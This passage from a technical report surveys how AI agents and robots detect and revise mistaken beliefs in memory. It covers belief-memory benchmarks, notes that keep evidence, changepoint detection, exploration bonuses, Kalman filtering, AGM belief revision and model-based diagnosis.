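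On ALFWorld, the household simulation, BeliefMem completed 58.7% of tasks with a memory built from 3,000 demonstrations, and 59.9% with half of them. The best competitor, ReadAgent, completed 54.0%, and an agent without memory about 22%. The lead over ReadAgent is not very secure, because BeliefMem scored below it at three of the six memory sizes Liao and colleagues tried. They built the memory from expert demonstrations before testing began, so these scores do not show an agent correcting its own mistakes.

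Liao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Keeping only the most likely conclusion cut ALFWorld completion from 59.9% to 28.7%. Keeping the alternative conclusions but hiding their scores cut it only to 51.8%, so most of the benefit on ALFWorld came from showing the agent more than one possibility. Hiding the scores mattered more on LoCoMo, where it lowered the result from 42.4 to 28.5. The single-conclusion version may be an unfairly weak comparison, though, since on ALFWorld it did worse than several competing systems that also store single conclusions.

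One experiment tested correction directly, using 102 cases in which a seriously wrong conclusion ranked high in memory and the correct one was missing from what the agent would retrieve. Each case then received ten more observations, some accurate and some misleading. BeliefMem ranked the correct conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that kept single conclusions, and took 4.75 steps on average to do so. However, the experimenters supplied the observations, so the agent never had to go back and check a conclusion itself.

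Keeping rival conclusions requires more storage and more processing at each write. BeliefMem used fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) per answer than its main competitors on LoCoMo, partly because of its limit of four conclusions, but Liao and colleagues concede that writing and merging entries still uses a lot of resources.

### Keeping the evidence behind a conclusion

An agent with limited space often saves its conclusion and discards the working. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested how this affects later corrections. In one set of problems, a model had to add up a shopping bill, such as seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. Kwon gave it a false subtotal for the pens, which led it to a wrong total. In a new session, the model had only a short note from the first one, and Kwon told it which subtotal was wrong without giving the right figure.

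Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 recovered the correct total in 99% and 100% of trials when the note contained the quantities and prices, but in none when it contained only the wrong total. Padding the note that had only the wrong total with irrelevant text made no difference, so its length did not cause the failures.

Unsurprisingly, a model cannot recompute a bill without the prices. Kwon's more interesting result is that a note with the wrong total can lead to more wrong answers than an empty note. With an empty note, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. With the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Four of the eight models tested gave more wrong answers with the wrong total than with the empty note. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined in both conditions.

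The four models could decline only because the answer format allowed it. When Kwon ran six models, including those four, with an answer field that required a number, they repeated the old wrong total in 49% to 100% of trials. When the note was empty, they sometimes invented a number, but it never matched the old total. Many software tools have required fields like this, so an agent's caution in conversation may not carry over to its actions.

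The same remedy worked on τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Notes that kept the customer's original request led to the correct action in 76% of trials, compared with 6% for notes that kept only the mistaken decision. Some weaker models acted wrongly even with an empty note, so the τ-bench results do not confirm that a bad note is worse than none.

Kwon wrote the best notes by hand, knowing which facts determined the answer. When he used a single prompt to have a language model keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the recovery rate was between 49% and 88%, depending on the task and the model reading the note. He recommends keeping both the conclusion and its source if there is room, although including the old conclusion lowered Llama's recovery rate from 100% to 95%.

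For the east door, a record that supports later correction could contain:

- **Observation:** one light push at 9:10 on Monday; the door did not move.
- **Source:** the robot's own arm sensor, in wet weather.
- **Conclusion:** probably locked, possibly stuck.
- **Derived beliefs:** the west route and the twelve-minute delivery estimate.
- **Gaps:** nobody has tried a hard push or asked the caretaker.

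The recorded time helps the robot tell a mistake from a change in the world. BeliefMem keeps dated old versions of beliefs to answer questions about the past, and these versions also let an agent restore a belief it was wrong to abandon. The source lets the robot give more weight to reliable witnesses, and the list of derived beliefs shows what to recheck if "locked" turns out to be false. Keeping all this takes space and upkeep, so it makes most sense for beliefs where a mistake would have serious consequences.

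### Marking gaps

A partial record can mislead if it looks complete. When Kwon's notes had too little room for the whole bill, Claude Opus 4.8 presented the sum of the surviving items as the full total in all 96 trials. When the note included a line with the number of original items it contained, Opus flagged the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only 6. Marking a gap therefore helps only if the model reading the note uses that information.

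An agent may also record an instruction without the reason for it. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) gives the example of a robot told to block open an office door by picking up a red block and dropping it beside the door. A robot that memorises this literally will always look for a red block, when it needs an object heavy enough to hold the door. The instructor never mentioned weight.

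Huffman and Laird's system, Instructo-Soar, tries to explain why each instruction leads to its goal. When it lacks the knowledge to complete an explanation, it chooses one of four options:

- **Delay the explanation.** The system stores the instruction and its situation as they are, and explains them once it knows more. It does this while learning a new procedure, because it cannot see the purpose of "move to the yellow table" until it has heard the remaining steps.
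- **Guess the missing piece.** "To turn on the light, push the button" suggests that the button controls the light, so the system infers this and asks the instructor to confirm it.
- **Ask for more instruction.** This is the default. Told never to grasp red blocks, the system asks why and learns that they are explosive.
- **Give up on explaining.** If the instructor will not say more, or too many pieces might be missing, the system generalises directly from the example.

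Delaying preserves the most information for later, since the robot keeps the original instruction, but until it can explain it, the robot can only repeat what it did in the same situation. Guessing gives the robot a general rule immediately, which it should mark as a guess. Asking takes up a person's time. A rule learned without an explanation is the hardest to repair, because the robot has no record of which features of the example mattered. For the east door, delaying would mean storing "did not move, cause unknown" until the robot sees someone get through.

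Earlier systems used only one of these options or tried several in a fixed order. Instructo-Soar chooses among them based on the type of instruction and its place in the conversation, because it cannot tell from an incomplete explanation which piece is missing. It worked in a simulated room with perfect perception. Huffman and Laird designed it only to extend incomplete knowledge and left handling incorrect knowledge to future work.

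## Noticing that something learned is wrong

A robot that has kept its evidence for "the east door is locked" can reconsider the belief at any time, but it usually needs a prompt, most often a prediction error, which is a difference between what the agent expected and what it observed. For example, the robot expects the door to stay shut, but its arm sensor registers the door opening.

A sensor reading may conflict with a robot's belief that a door is locked for three reasons. The reading may be noise, for instance because the sensor misfired or somebody with a key was coming through. The belief may be an old mistake, because the door was never locked. Or the world may have changed, because someone has since unlocked the door. The robot should keep its belief if the reading is noise, correct it if it was a mistake, and update it if the world changed.

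### Noise, mistake or change

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the door is locked. Each time it tries the door, its sensor registers an opening with 90% probability if the door is unlocked and 10% if it is locked. Such a reading is nine times more likely if the door is unlocked, so by Bayes' rule each one divides the odds on "locked" by nine. After three such readings, the odds have fallen from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, then about 1.2 to 1, then about 0.14 to 1. The corresponding probabilities after each reading are about 92%, 55% and 12%.

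After one opening, noise is still the best explanation, so the robot can reasonably take the detour again, but it should keep the lower figure. If it dismisses the reading as noise and goes back to 99%, it will do the same after the next opening and never revise its belief.

The size of a single surprise is also a poor sign of whether a belief is wrong. The robot put the chance of an opening at 11% before the first one and 46% before the third. The third opening therefore hardly surprised it, yet lowered its belief more than either of the other two did.

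This calculation assumes the door has been in the same state all along, so it cannot distinguish a mistake from a change in the door. To tell them apart, the robot needs its earlier observations. The table compares three explanations for two records, assuming the robot began with even odds and the door has a 1% chance of changing state between visits.

| Record | Locked throughout; the openings are noise | Never locked | Locked, then unlocked just before the openings |
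|---|---|---|---|
| One failed push, then three openings | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Ten failed pushes, then three openings | 12% | almost 0% | 88% |

The same three openings point to a mistake in one case and to a change in the other.

These figures depend on the sensor's errors being independent. If the sensor has jammed and reports every door as open, three readings provide no more evidence than one, and the robot can't use them to tell a fault that began this morning from a change in the door. To rule out a fault, it needs a different kind of evidence, such as a camera image or a report from the caretaker.

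### Working out when the world changed

The table allows for a change at only one moment. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method for weighing every possible moment of change as observations arrive. One of its motivating examples is a robot that navigates using old sensor data after somebody has closed a door.

They call the number of observations since the last change the run length. The robot does not know this number, so it keeps a probability for each possible value. For each one it also keeps a separate estimate of how often the door opens, based only on the observations in that run. After each new observation, it goes through these steps:

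1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new observation was, using only the observations in that run.
2. Multiply the old probability of the run length by this figure and by the chance that nothing changed. The result is the weight of a run that is one observation longer.
3. Repeat the multiplication with the chance of a change instead, and add up the results for all run lengths. The total is the weight of run length zero.
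4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities.
5. Add the observation to the estimate for each continuing run, and give run length zero a fresh estimate.
6. Predict the next observation by averaging the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

If $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the figure from step 1 and $H$ is the chance of a change, steps 2 and 3 are

$$P(r_t = r+1,\, x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$

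$$P(r_t = 0,\, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r} P(r_{t-1}=r,\, x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,H$$

As openings accumulate, the robot shifts probability from the long run, which predicts another failure, to a short run that began recently. It never has to declare that a change has happened. Its predictions become less certain for a while because the short run contains little data.

The designer has to supply $H$. In the simplest version it is constant at $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of observations between changes. Suppose the robot has seen ten failed pushes and started with no opinion about how often the door opens. If it compares only "no change" with "a change just after the tenth push", it needs two openings in a row to favour the change if $\lambda$ is 10, four if $\lambda$ is 100, and six if $\lambda$ is 1,000. Expecting frequent change makes the robot respond faster to real changes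 but also react more strongly to flukes. After a single opening, which may be a fluke, it gives the change a 40% chance if $\lambda$ is 10 and 0.6% if $\lambda$ is 1,000.

When only one failed push comes before three openings and $\lambda$ is 100, the method strongly favours grouping all four observations into a single run. It then raises its estimate of how often the door opens, which is the right way to treat an early mistake.

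Adams and MacKay set $\lambda$ by hand, at 250 for measurements of rock in a well and for daily stock returns, and at 1,000 weeks for coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length drops to zero where the average reading jumps. They present the results as plots without error rates, so the results demonstrate the method more than they test it. *BLAST* (2025), which adapts the method to images, recommends that designers use what they know about how changes arise and otherwise assume a constant rate. For a door that a caretaker locks at six every evening, a designer would set a high chance of change at six and a low one at noon.

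The method also treats the periods before and after a change as unrelated, so a robot using it would have to relearn every morning that the door is open, even after a year of identical days. The number of possible run lengths grows with every observation, although Adams and MacKay keep the average computation per observation roughly constant by discarding the least likely ones.

### Mistakes that never meet contrary evidence

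None of these calculations helps a robot that takes the west stairs and no longer pushes the east door. If it had wrongly believed the door was open, it would have pushed it and soon found out. Experience therefore tends to correct mistakes that make an option look too good, but an agent that avoids an option can underrate it indefinitely.

Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners that repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. They call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones as well.

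A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average payoff is positive, or only once more if it is negative. Its final estimate is the average of all the payoffs it has seen. Across many such learners, the final estimates average −0.141, and 58.7% are negative.

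The averaging is fair, but the small second sample leaves an unlucky early estimate mostly uncorrected. If the first two tries average +1, ten further tries are expected to lower the estimate to about 0.17. If they average −1, the single further try is expected to raise it only to about −0.67.

Bayesian learners, which take sample size into account, avoid part of the problem. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average across learners. But when the payoffs and the initial beliefs both follow a normal distribution, more than half of the learners end up below that average. The bias in simple averages fades as samples accumulate, which helps an animal that keeps coming across the plant it likes less, but not a robot that has stopped pushing the door.

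Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly, for instance with a smaller step size (the fraction of a prediction error by which an estimate moves), or when they act less precisely or remember less reliably. Such learners go back to options that an efficient learner would have dropped, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

### Paying to look again

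A robot that is confidently wrong about a door will not go back to check it if it decides by calculating the value of information. An exploration bonus can make the robot go back, because it rewards actions the robot hasn't tried for a while, however bad the robot believes them to be.

Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, tested such a bonus in an agent called Dyna-Q+. The agent learns a model of its surroundings from real moves, and after each real move it rehearses ten imagined ones in the model. If it has not tried an action for $n$ steps, the learning rule treats the reward $r$ as

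$$r + \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the bonus. Because the imagined moves include the bonus, the agent can plan a long route just to test something at the end of it.

In a simplified version for the delivery robot, the bonus is $\sqrt{n}$ minutes after $n$ trips without trying the door. The detour takes 10 minutes and trying a locked door takes 15, so even a robot that is certain the door is locked will try it after about 25 trips. If the door is locked, the robot loses five minutes, which averages 12 seconds per delivery over those trips. If the door is unlocked, the robot finds a four-minute route and saves six minutes on every later trip.

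Sutton compared agents with and without the bonus in two small mazes. In one, he blocked a short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one elsewhere. Both versions of Dyna-Q found the new path after about 800 more steps, because the old path had visibly stopped working. In the other maze, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path usable. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. Plain Dyna-Q planned with a model that contained no shortcut, so it had no reason to look for one.

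Before the shortcut opened, the bonus made Dyna-Q+ earn slightly less than the version without it, and Sutton notes that Dyna-Q+ would eventually fall behind in a world that never changes. He suggests that the agent could learn to adjust $\epsilon$ to how variable its surroundings are. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derive bonuses from a statistical model of what the agent is uncertain about, since calculating the ideal balance between exploring and exploiting is generally infeasible.

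Sutton's mazes had only 54 squares, and no move could do any damage. In a real building, an agent that tests every neglected action would eventually pull the fire alarm. Designers can restrict the bonus to low-risk, reversible actions, but the agent then needs another way to correct its false beliefs about dangerous ones, such as asking someone.

### Overlooking evidence that has arrived

An agent can also receive contrary evidence and fail to use it. Many language-model agents keep a running summary of their task and rewrite it after every step, using the old summary and the latest observation. A false claim in the old summary can pass into the new one simply because it was already there. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-consistency bias.

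In one episode, the summary described the agent as being in the bathroom and a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. When the model rewrote the summary, it corrected the location but still described the pot as containing the substance.

Over the next steps, the false claim about the pot stayed in the summary although the agent repeatedly saw that the pot was empty. The claim then became too vague to judge and finally disappeared, without ever being replaced by the fact that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the corrected location became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen. Nothing in the surroundings had changed, so these were all errors in rewriting the summary. Dropping a false claim, as happened with the pot, could look like a correction in a simple count of false claims,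 but it leaves the agent with no information about the pot.

Choi and colleagues chose this episode after the fact and do not report how often such errors occur. Their aggregate figures are task scores for agents trained with different extra objectives. Training Llama 3.2 3B to also predict reward-related labels raised its score on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, from 45.2 to 49.0. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, completion rose from 92.5% to 95.5%, or four more tasks out of 134.

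Another objective made the model's internal representation less sensitive to changes to the old summary, which might weaken inherited errors. It raised the scores to 48.6 and 94.8%. But the same weights write the summary and choose the actions, so the gains may have come from better actions. An agent that relies less on its old summary may also lose true claims along with false ones. The scores cannot show whether either objective made the summaries more accurate.

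### Sorting conflicts before changing the memory

Some memory systems assess a conflict before they change anything. *PreCoMem* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for conversational agents. The system retrieves the memories most relevant to a new message and calculates a surprise score. Half of the score reflects how far the message differs in meaning from those memories, and half how strongly it contradicts them. The system then multiplies the score by a reliability figure, which is high when a few memories match the message much better than the rest and low when many match about equally well.

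The result determines what happens next:

- **Up to 0.2 (MAINTAIN):** the system raises its confidence in memories that the message supports.
- **Between 0.2 and 0.6 (PROFILE):** it stores a hypothesis with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. Further support can turn the hypothesis into a fact once its confidence reaches 0.8, and most hypotheses without support fade.
- **Above 0.6 (CORRECT):** it records the new statement as a fact with a confidence of 0.85 and lowers its confidence in whatever the statement contradicts. With a score of 0.8, a fully contradicted fact drops from 0.9 to about 0.4.

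Zhong and colleagues tested this on five simulated dialogues of 350 turns, in which a user's attitude reverses amid irrelevant remarks with similar keywords. After the reversal, PreCoMem's accuracy settled at 84%. Three competing systems reached 78% to 80%, and Mem0 reached 54%. Without the PROFILE stage, PreCoMem reached only 72%, which supports the idea of holding back doubtful evidence until more arrives. Without CORRECT, it settled at 77% and took until turn 320 to recover, compared with turn 250 for the full system. PreCoMem's lead was smaller on LoCoMo, the set of questions about long conversations, where it scored 85.1% with GPT-4.1 and the best competitor scored 84.0%.

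Zhong and colleagues designed the drift test themselves. It also contains only genuine changes of attitude, so it measures updates but not the correction of old mistakes. If ten memories match a message equally well, the reliability figure is zero, which makes the surprise score zero even if the message flatly contradicts them.

PreCoMem separates noise from contradiction, but it does not label a contradiction as either a mistake or a change. The system lowers its confidence in "likes coffee" both when a user switches from coffee to tea and when the user never liked coffee and the system had misunderstood. The difference matters for questions about the past, such as what the user was drinking last year.

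*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends distinguishing between a newer state that replaces an older one, a user's correction of something wrong, and two statements that hold in different contexts. This report calls the changes these cases require an update, a correction and a completion, respectively. The survey warns against handling all three by keeping the newest information. By contrast, the instructions in *AMA* (2026), another memory system, have the model apply a single rule whenever a new value is "more up-to-date or correct".

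Labelling is difficult when a conflict is only implied. In *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested reached only 55.2% accuracy in such cases. *MemConflict* (2026) tests labelling more directly by scoring whether a system recognises a real update, a pair of incompatible claims, or the condition under which a preference holds.

A conflict may also be a sign that other stored information is wrong. If only an address is outdated, correcting it is enough, but if the user has moved to another country, much of the memory may be out of date. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing answers given with and without the memory to learn whether the memory has been helping or hurting.

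When the evidence cannot settle a conflict, an agent can leave it open. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory that stores an unresolved conflict as its own state, whereas comparable systems keep the entry with the later timestamp. The agent can then ask the user, who often knows the answer. Current agents are poor at this. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports tests on conflicts that the stored evidence could not resolve, in which seeking clarification was the main weakness among the five abilities scored.

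## Deciding what to change and by how much

A robot that notices its prediction was wrong still has to decide what to change. If the prediction was a number, such as a waiting time, the robot mainly has to decide how far to move the estimate. If the prediction followed from several beliefs, the robot first has to work out which of them caused the error, and it may only need to add an exception to one.

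### Moving an estimate

Many learning agents adjust a number by the same rule, which *Multi armed bandits*, a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives in this form:

$$\text{new} = \text{old} + \text{step size} \times (\text{observed} - \text{old})$$

The difference in brackets is the prediction error. With a step size of 0, the agent ignores the new observation, and with a step size of 1, it forgets everything except that observation. Setting the step size for the $n$th observation to $1/n$ gives a plain average, so an agent can keep an average without storing the observations.

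The hundredth observation moves a plain average by only 1% of the error. This works well for a quantity that never changes, but it makes the average slow to follow one that does. With a constant step size of 0.1, the latest observation always counts for 10% of the estimate, the one before it for 9%, the one before that for 8.1%, and so on.

Suppose a robot has passed through the north door 100 times without waiting, and then a new badge reader adds a one-minute wait to every trip. The table shows how many more trips each method needs before its estimate of the wait reaches 0.9 minutes. It also shows how much random variation in single trips would disturb the estimate, taking the variance of one trip as 1.

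| Step size | Trips needed to reach 0.9 | Noise variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ (plain average) | 900 | 0.01 after 100 trips, and still falling |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.333 |

With a constant step size $\alpha$, the variance of the estimate settles at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ times the variance of a single trip. A step size of 0.1 therefore leaves the estimate about as noisy as an average of the last 19 trips, no matter how many more trips the robot makes. If single trip times have a standard deviation of one minute, the estimate continues to fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 14 seconds.

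*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) gives a bound on the total squared error that covers both problems. With two of its constants set to 1, the bound for a constant step $\eta$ over $T$ observations is

$$\frac{d^2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2\,T}{2-\eta} + \frac{W}{\eta^2}$$

Here $d$ is the error of the first estimate, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $W$ measures how much the true value moves. A larger step shrinks the first term, which comes from the initial error, and the last term, which comes from lagging behind the true value, but it increases the middle term, which comes from noise. If the first estimate is exact, the step that minimises a slightly looser version of this bound is proportional to the cube root of $W/(\sigma^2T)$. An eightfold rise in $W$ therefore only doubles the best step, so a rough idea of how fast the true value moves is enough to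 choose a reasonable step.

A constant step can be useful even in a world that doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* reports a small problem on which a learner that keeps tracking does better than any learner that settles on one answer, and reports the same result in computer Go. This can happen when an agent's model is too simple for its world. A robot that stores a single walking speed for a whole building will do better if it lets the stored value drop in the crowded wing and rise again in the quiet one.

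Different beliefs may also need to change at different rates. In *Learning to Forget* (2026), one network learned to imitate another. Some of the second network's outputs changed quickly, some slowly and some not at all. The FADE method adjusted how fast the learner's weights decayed towards zero. This decay controls forgetting, not the step size. FADE had lower error than fixed decay on all three groups of outputs.

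### Setting the step from uncertainty

A large error should move an estimate a long way if the estimate was a guess, but not if it rests on a hundred careful measurements. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, calculates the step from this difference. For a single number, let $P$ be the variance of the agent's current estimate and $R$ the variance of one observation. If the agent moves by a fraction $K$ of the prediction error, the variance of its new estimate is

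$$(1-K)^2P + K^2R$$

The first part is the uncertainty left over from the old estimate, and the second is the noise that the observation brings in. The total is smallest when

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

This fraction is the Kalman gain. After the adjustment, the variance of the estimate falls to $(1-K)P$.

Suppose the robot guesses that a new route takes 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, so $P = 9$. Single trips vary with a standard deviation of 1 minute, so $R = 1$. The gain is 0.9, and if the first trip takes 8 minutes, the estimate drops from 12 to 8.4. The variance falls to 0.9, so the next gain is 0.47. By the tenth trip the gain is about 0.1, and an error of 4 minutes moves the estimate by only 24 seconds.

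If the robot assumes that the true time never changes, the gain keeps shrinking, much like the $1/n$ of a plain average. To stay responsive, the robot adds a small amount $Q$ to $P$ before each observation to allow for changes since the last one. With $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.011$, the gain levels off at 0.1. A constant step of 0.1 is therefore the right long-run choice when the variance of the quantity's random drift between observations is about 1% of the variance of the noise.

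The basic filter doesn't use the size of its errors to calculate the gain. $P$ depends only on the starting uncertainty, $Q$, $R$ and the number of observations. If the designer has set $Q$ to zero and a carpenter repairs the door after a hundred trips, the robot will make one large error after another and still correct its estimate by only 1% of each error. It needs a separate check for surprising runs of errors, such as the changepoint method of Adams and MacKay, to detect when to raise $P$ again.

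An agent can also learn how to adjust. AURA, the system in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026), adapts models such as wireless receivers to changing conditions. It first learns how a small set of numbers representing the model's best current parameters tends to move, then tracks those numbers with Kalman-style calculations. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) studies gated linear attention, a language model component that can discount older parts of its context. This lets the model follow a drifting quantity without changing its weights.

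### Choosing among beliefs that conflict

An estimate can move part of the way towards an observation, but a robot that stores "the east door is locked" as a sentence has to keep it or drop it. Suppose the robot believes three things: the east door is locked, a locked door opens only with a key, and visitors have no keys. It then sees a visitor open the door. Any two of these beliefs are compatible with what it saw, but all three are not, so logic requires the robot to give up at least one but doesn't determine which.

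The standard theory of such choices is AGM, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes its three operations on a set of beliefs $K$. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a sentence $p$ and everything that follows from it, and removes nothing. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes beliefs until the rest no longer imply $p$. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever it must to keep the beliefs consistent. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

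$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

The robot first gives up enough to stop implying that no visitor opened the door, and then adds that one did.

To contract its beliefs, the robot lists the largest subsets that no longer imply the unwanted sentence, which here are the three pairs. It selects the best subset or, if several tie, keeps only the beliefs they share. If it cannot choose between dropping "the door is locked" and dropping "visitors have no keys", it drops both and keeps "a locked door opens only with a key".

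Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, or how useful they are for explaining things and making decisions. An agent should give up the least entrenched beliefs first, so it would normally give up a single fact before a law of nature. The robot's rule about locks and keys helps it predict how every door in the building will behave. Its belief that the east door is locked rests on one push and concerns only that door, so the robot should give up that belief first.

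The theory restricts how beliefs can be ranked but doesn't supply a ranking. For example, a belief can never rank above something it implies, because an agent that gives up the consequence must give up the belief too. The designer has to decide, or the agent has to learn, whether the belief that visitors have no keys ranks above the belief about the state of the east door.

AGM is meant to make an agent give up as few beliefs as possible, but its rules for revision don't guarantee this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent can satisfy them by discarding all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts any of them. A robot that did this would forget the layout of the building when it saw the visitor open the door. Some later versions of the theory add conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information, and others let the agent reject the new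 information.

Another criticism of AGM is that it assumes an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, which makes its belief set infinite. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of work on belief change, notes that real agents cannot represent or compute with such a set. In practice, then, AGM gives designers a standard for judging revision methods, but they still have to find one that a computer can run.

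### Does a regained belief bring back the rest?

The most disputed part of AGM is the recovery postulate:

$$K \subseteq (K \div p) + p$$

If an agent gives up $p$ and later accepts $p$ again, this postulate requires the agent to regain every belief it gave up along with $p$. That is plausible in some cases. For example, someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, seems to regain her earlier beliefs.

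The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against the recovery postulate. Someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. This person learns that George may not be a criminal and gives up both beliefs. The person then learns that George is a shoplifter, and so believes again that he is a criminal. The recovery postulate requires the person to also believe again that George is a mass murderer.

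The problem comes from an implied belief that nobody would think to write down. Anyone who believes that George is a mass murderer is also committed to "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer". This conditional doesn't support the claim that he is a criminal, so contraction keeps it when that claim is given up. If the agent later learns that George committed any crime, the conditional makes it believe again that he is a mass murderer. A robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives up both "the east door is bolted" and "the east door won't open", then finds a heavy box blocking the door. It learns that the door won't open after all, and recovery makes it believe again that the door is bolted.

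One way to avoid this is to store a belief base, which contains only the beliefs the agent holds in their own right. The agent then loses a derived belief when it gives up the beliefs that support it, and the troublesome conditional is never in the base. Two agents can also believe the same things for different reasons and react differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, while Bob believes that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

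Belief bases are finite, which also makes them more practical, and truth maintenance systems go further by recording which beliefs support which. For full belief sets, nobody has found a satisfactory form of contraction without recovery. The best-known attempt, severe withdrawal, has the odd result that for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them requires giving up the other. If a scholar could stop believing that her car is outside while keeping her views on Shakespeare, she could not give up those views without also giving up her belief about the car.

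### Changed worlds and repeated changes

AGM revision is for new information about the same situation. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave different rules, which they called update, for when the situation has changed. Revision and update give the two conclusions in the earlier example, where the robot knew that the east door or the north door was open and then learned that the east door was shut. In revision, the robot deletes every possibility that doesn't fit the new report, which leaves only "east shut, north open". In update, it changes each possibility as little as it can to fit the report. For example, "east open, north shut" becomes "both shut", while "east shut, north open" stays as it is, so the robot cannot tell whether the north door is open.

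The robot can make this choice explicit by attaching a time to each belief, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits to Katsuno and Mendelzon. If the robot has recorded that exactly one door was open at 9:00, it can infer whether the north door was open then from a report that the east door was shut at 9:00, but not from a report that the east door was shut at 10:00. It can reason the same way in both cases, provided it knows which time each report refers to.

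Agents also have to revise their beliefs repeatedly, but the original AGM rules cover only one change at a time. Once the robot has accepted that the east door sticks, the rules do not determine how entrenched the new belief is, so the next contrary report might overturn it immediately or have no effect. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. These are based on the idea that learning $p$ should not change how the agent ranks the situations in which $p$ is true among themselves, or how it ranks those in which $p$ is false. It should only make the situations in which $p$ is true more plausible relative to those in which $p$ is false.

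When later information contradicts earlier information, the most questionable of the four postulates requires the agent to believe exactly what it would have believed if it had never received the earlier information. Suppose the robot has no opinion about either door, and a caretaker tells it, "the east door and the north door are both open". The robot then sees that the east door is shut. Because this contradicts the caretaker's statement, the postulate requires the robot to discard what he said about the north door too. That may be wise if the caretaker is unreliable, but otherwise the robot loses good information. If he had made two separate statements, the robot could have kept the one about the north door.

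The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide disagreement about which rules for repeated belief revision are adequate. The question also matters for learning from data, where changes arrive in long sequences. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) treats machine learning as repeated revision.

### Finding the culprit

The robot can often narrow down what went wrong by comparing several failures. Suppose it relies on three assumptions:

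- $a$: the east door is unlocked.
- $b$: a light push is strong enough to move an unlocked door.
- $c$: the north door is unlocked.

The agent predicts from assumptions $a$ and $b$ that a light push will open the east door, and from $b$ and $c$ that a light push will open the north door. Both pushes fail, so at least one assumption in $\{a, b\}$ must be false, and at least one in $\{b, c\}$. Reiter (1987) calls such groups conflict sets in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*.

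A diagnosis, in his theory, is a set of faults that explains every conflict and contains nothing superfluous. It must therefore include at least one member of each conflict set, and it must stop doing so if any fault is taken out. The robot can find all the diagnoses by building a tree:

1. Start with one conflict set, {a, b}, and make a branch for each member.
2. On the branch for $b$, look for a conflict set that does not contain $b$. There is none, so {b} is a diagnosis.
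3. On the branch for $a$, the conflict set {b, c} is still unexplained, so split the branch again.
4. Adding $b$ gives {a, b}, which contains the diagnosis {b} and is therefore superfluous. Adding $c$ gives {a, c}, which is a diagnosis.

Either the light push is too weak, or both doors are locked. The tree grows one level at a time, so the agent finds the diagnoses with the fewest faults first and can stop early if those with more faults seem too unlikely. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that Reiter's published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and corrected it.

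Reiter meant the theory to be general, covering medicine and databases as well as electronic circuits. One of his examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds binary digits, in which both outputs are wrong. A fault in one particular gate would explain both outputs, and so would either of two pairs of faults. One run of the method found these three diagnoses by computing only two of the twelve possible conflict sets, which saves time because computing a conflict set can be slow. Logicians have a similar method called kernel contraction, in which the agent finds every minimal group of beliefs that implies the unwanted sentence and removes at least one belief from each group.

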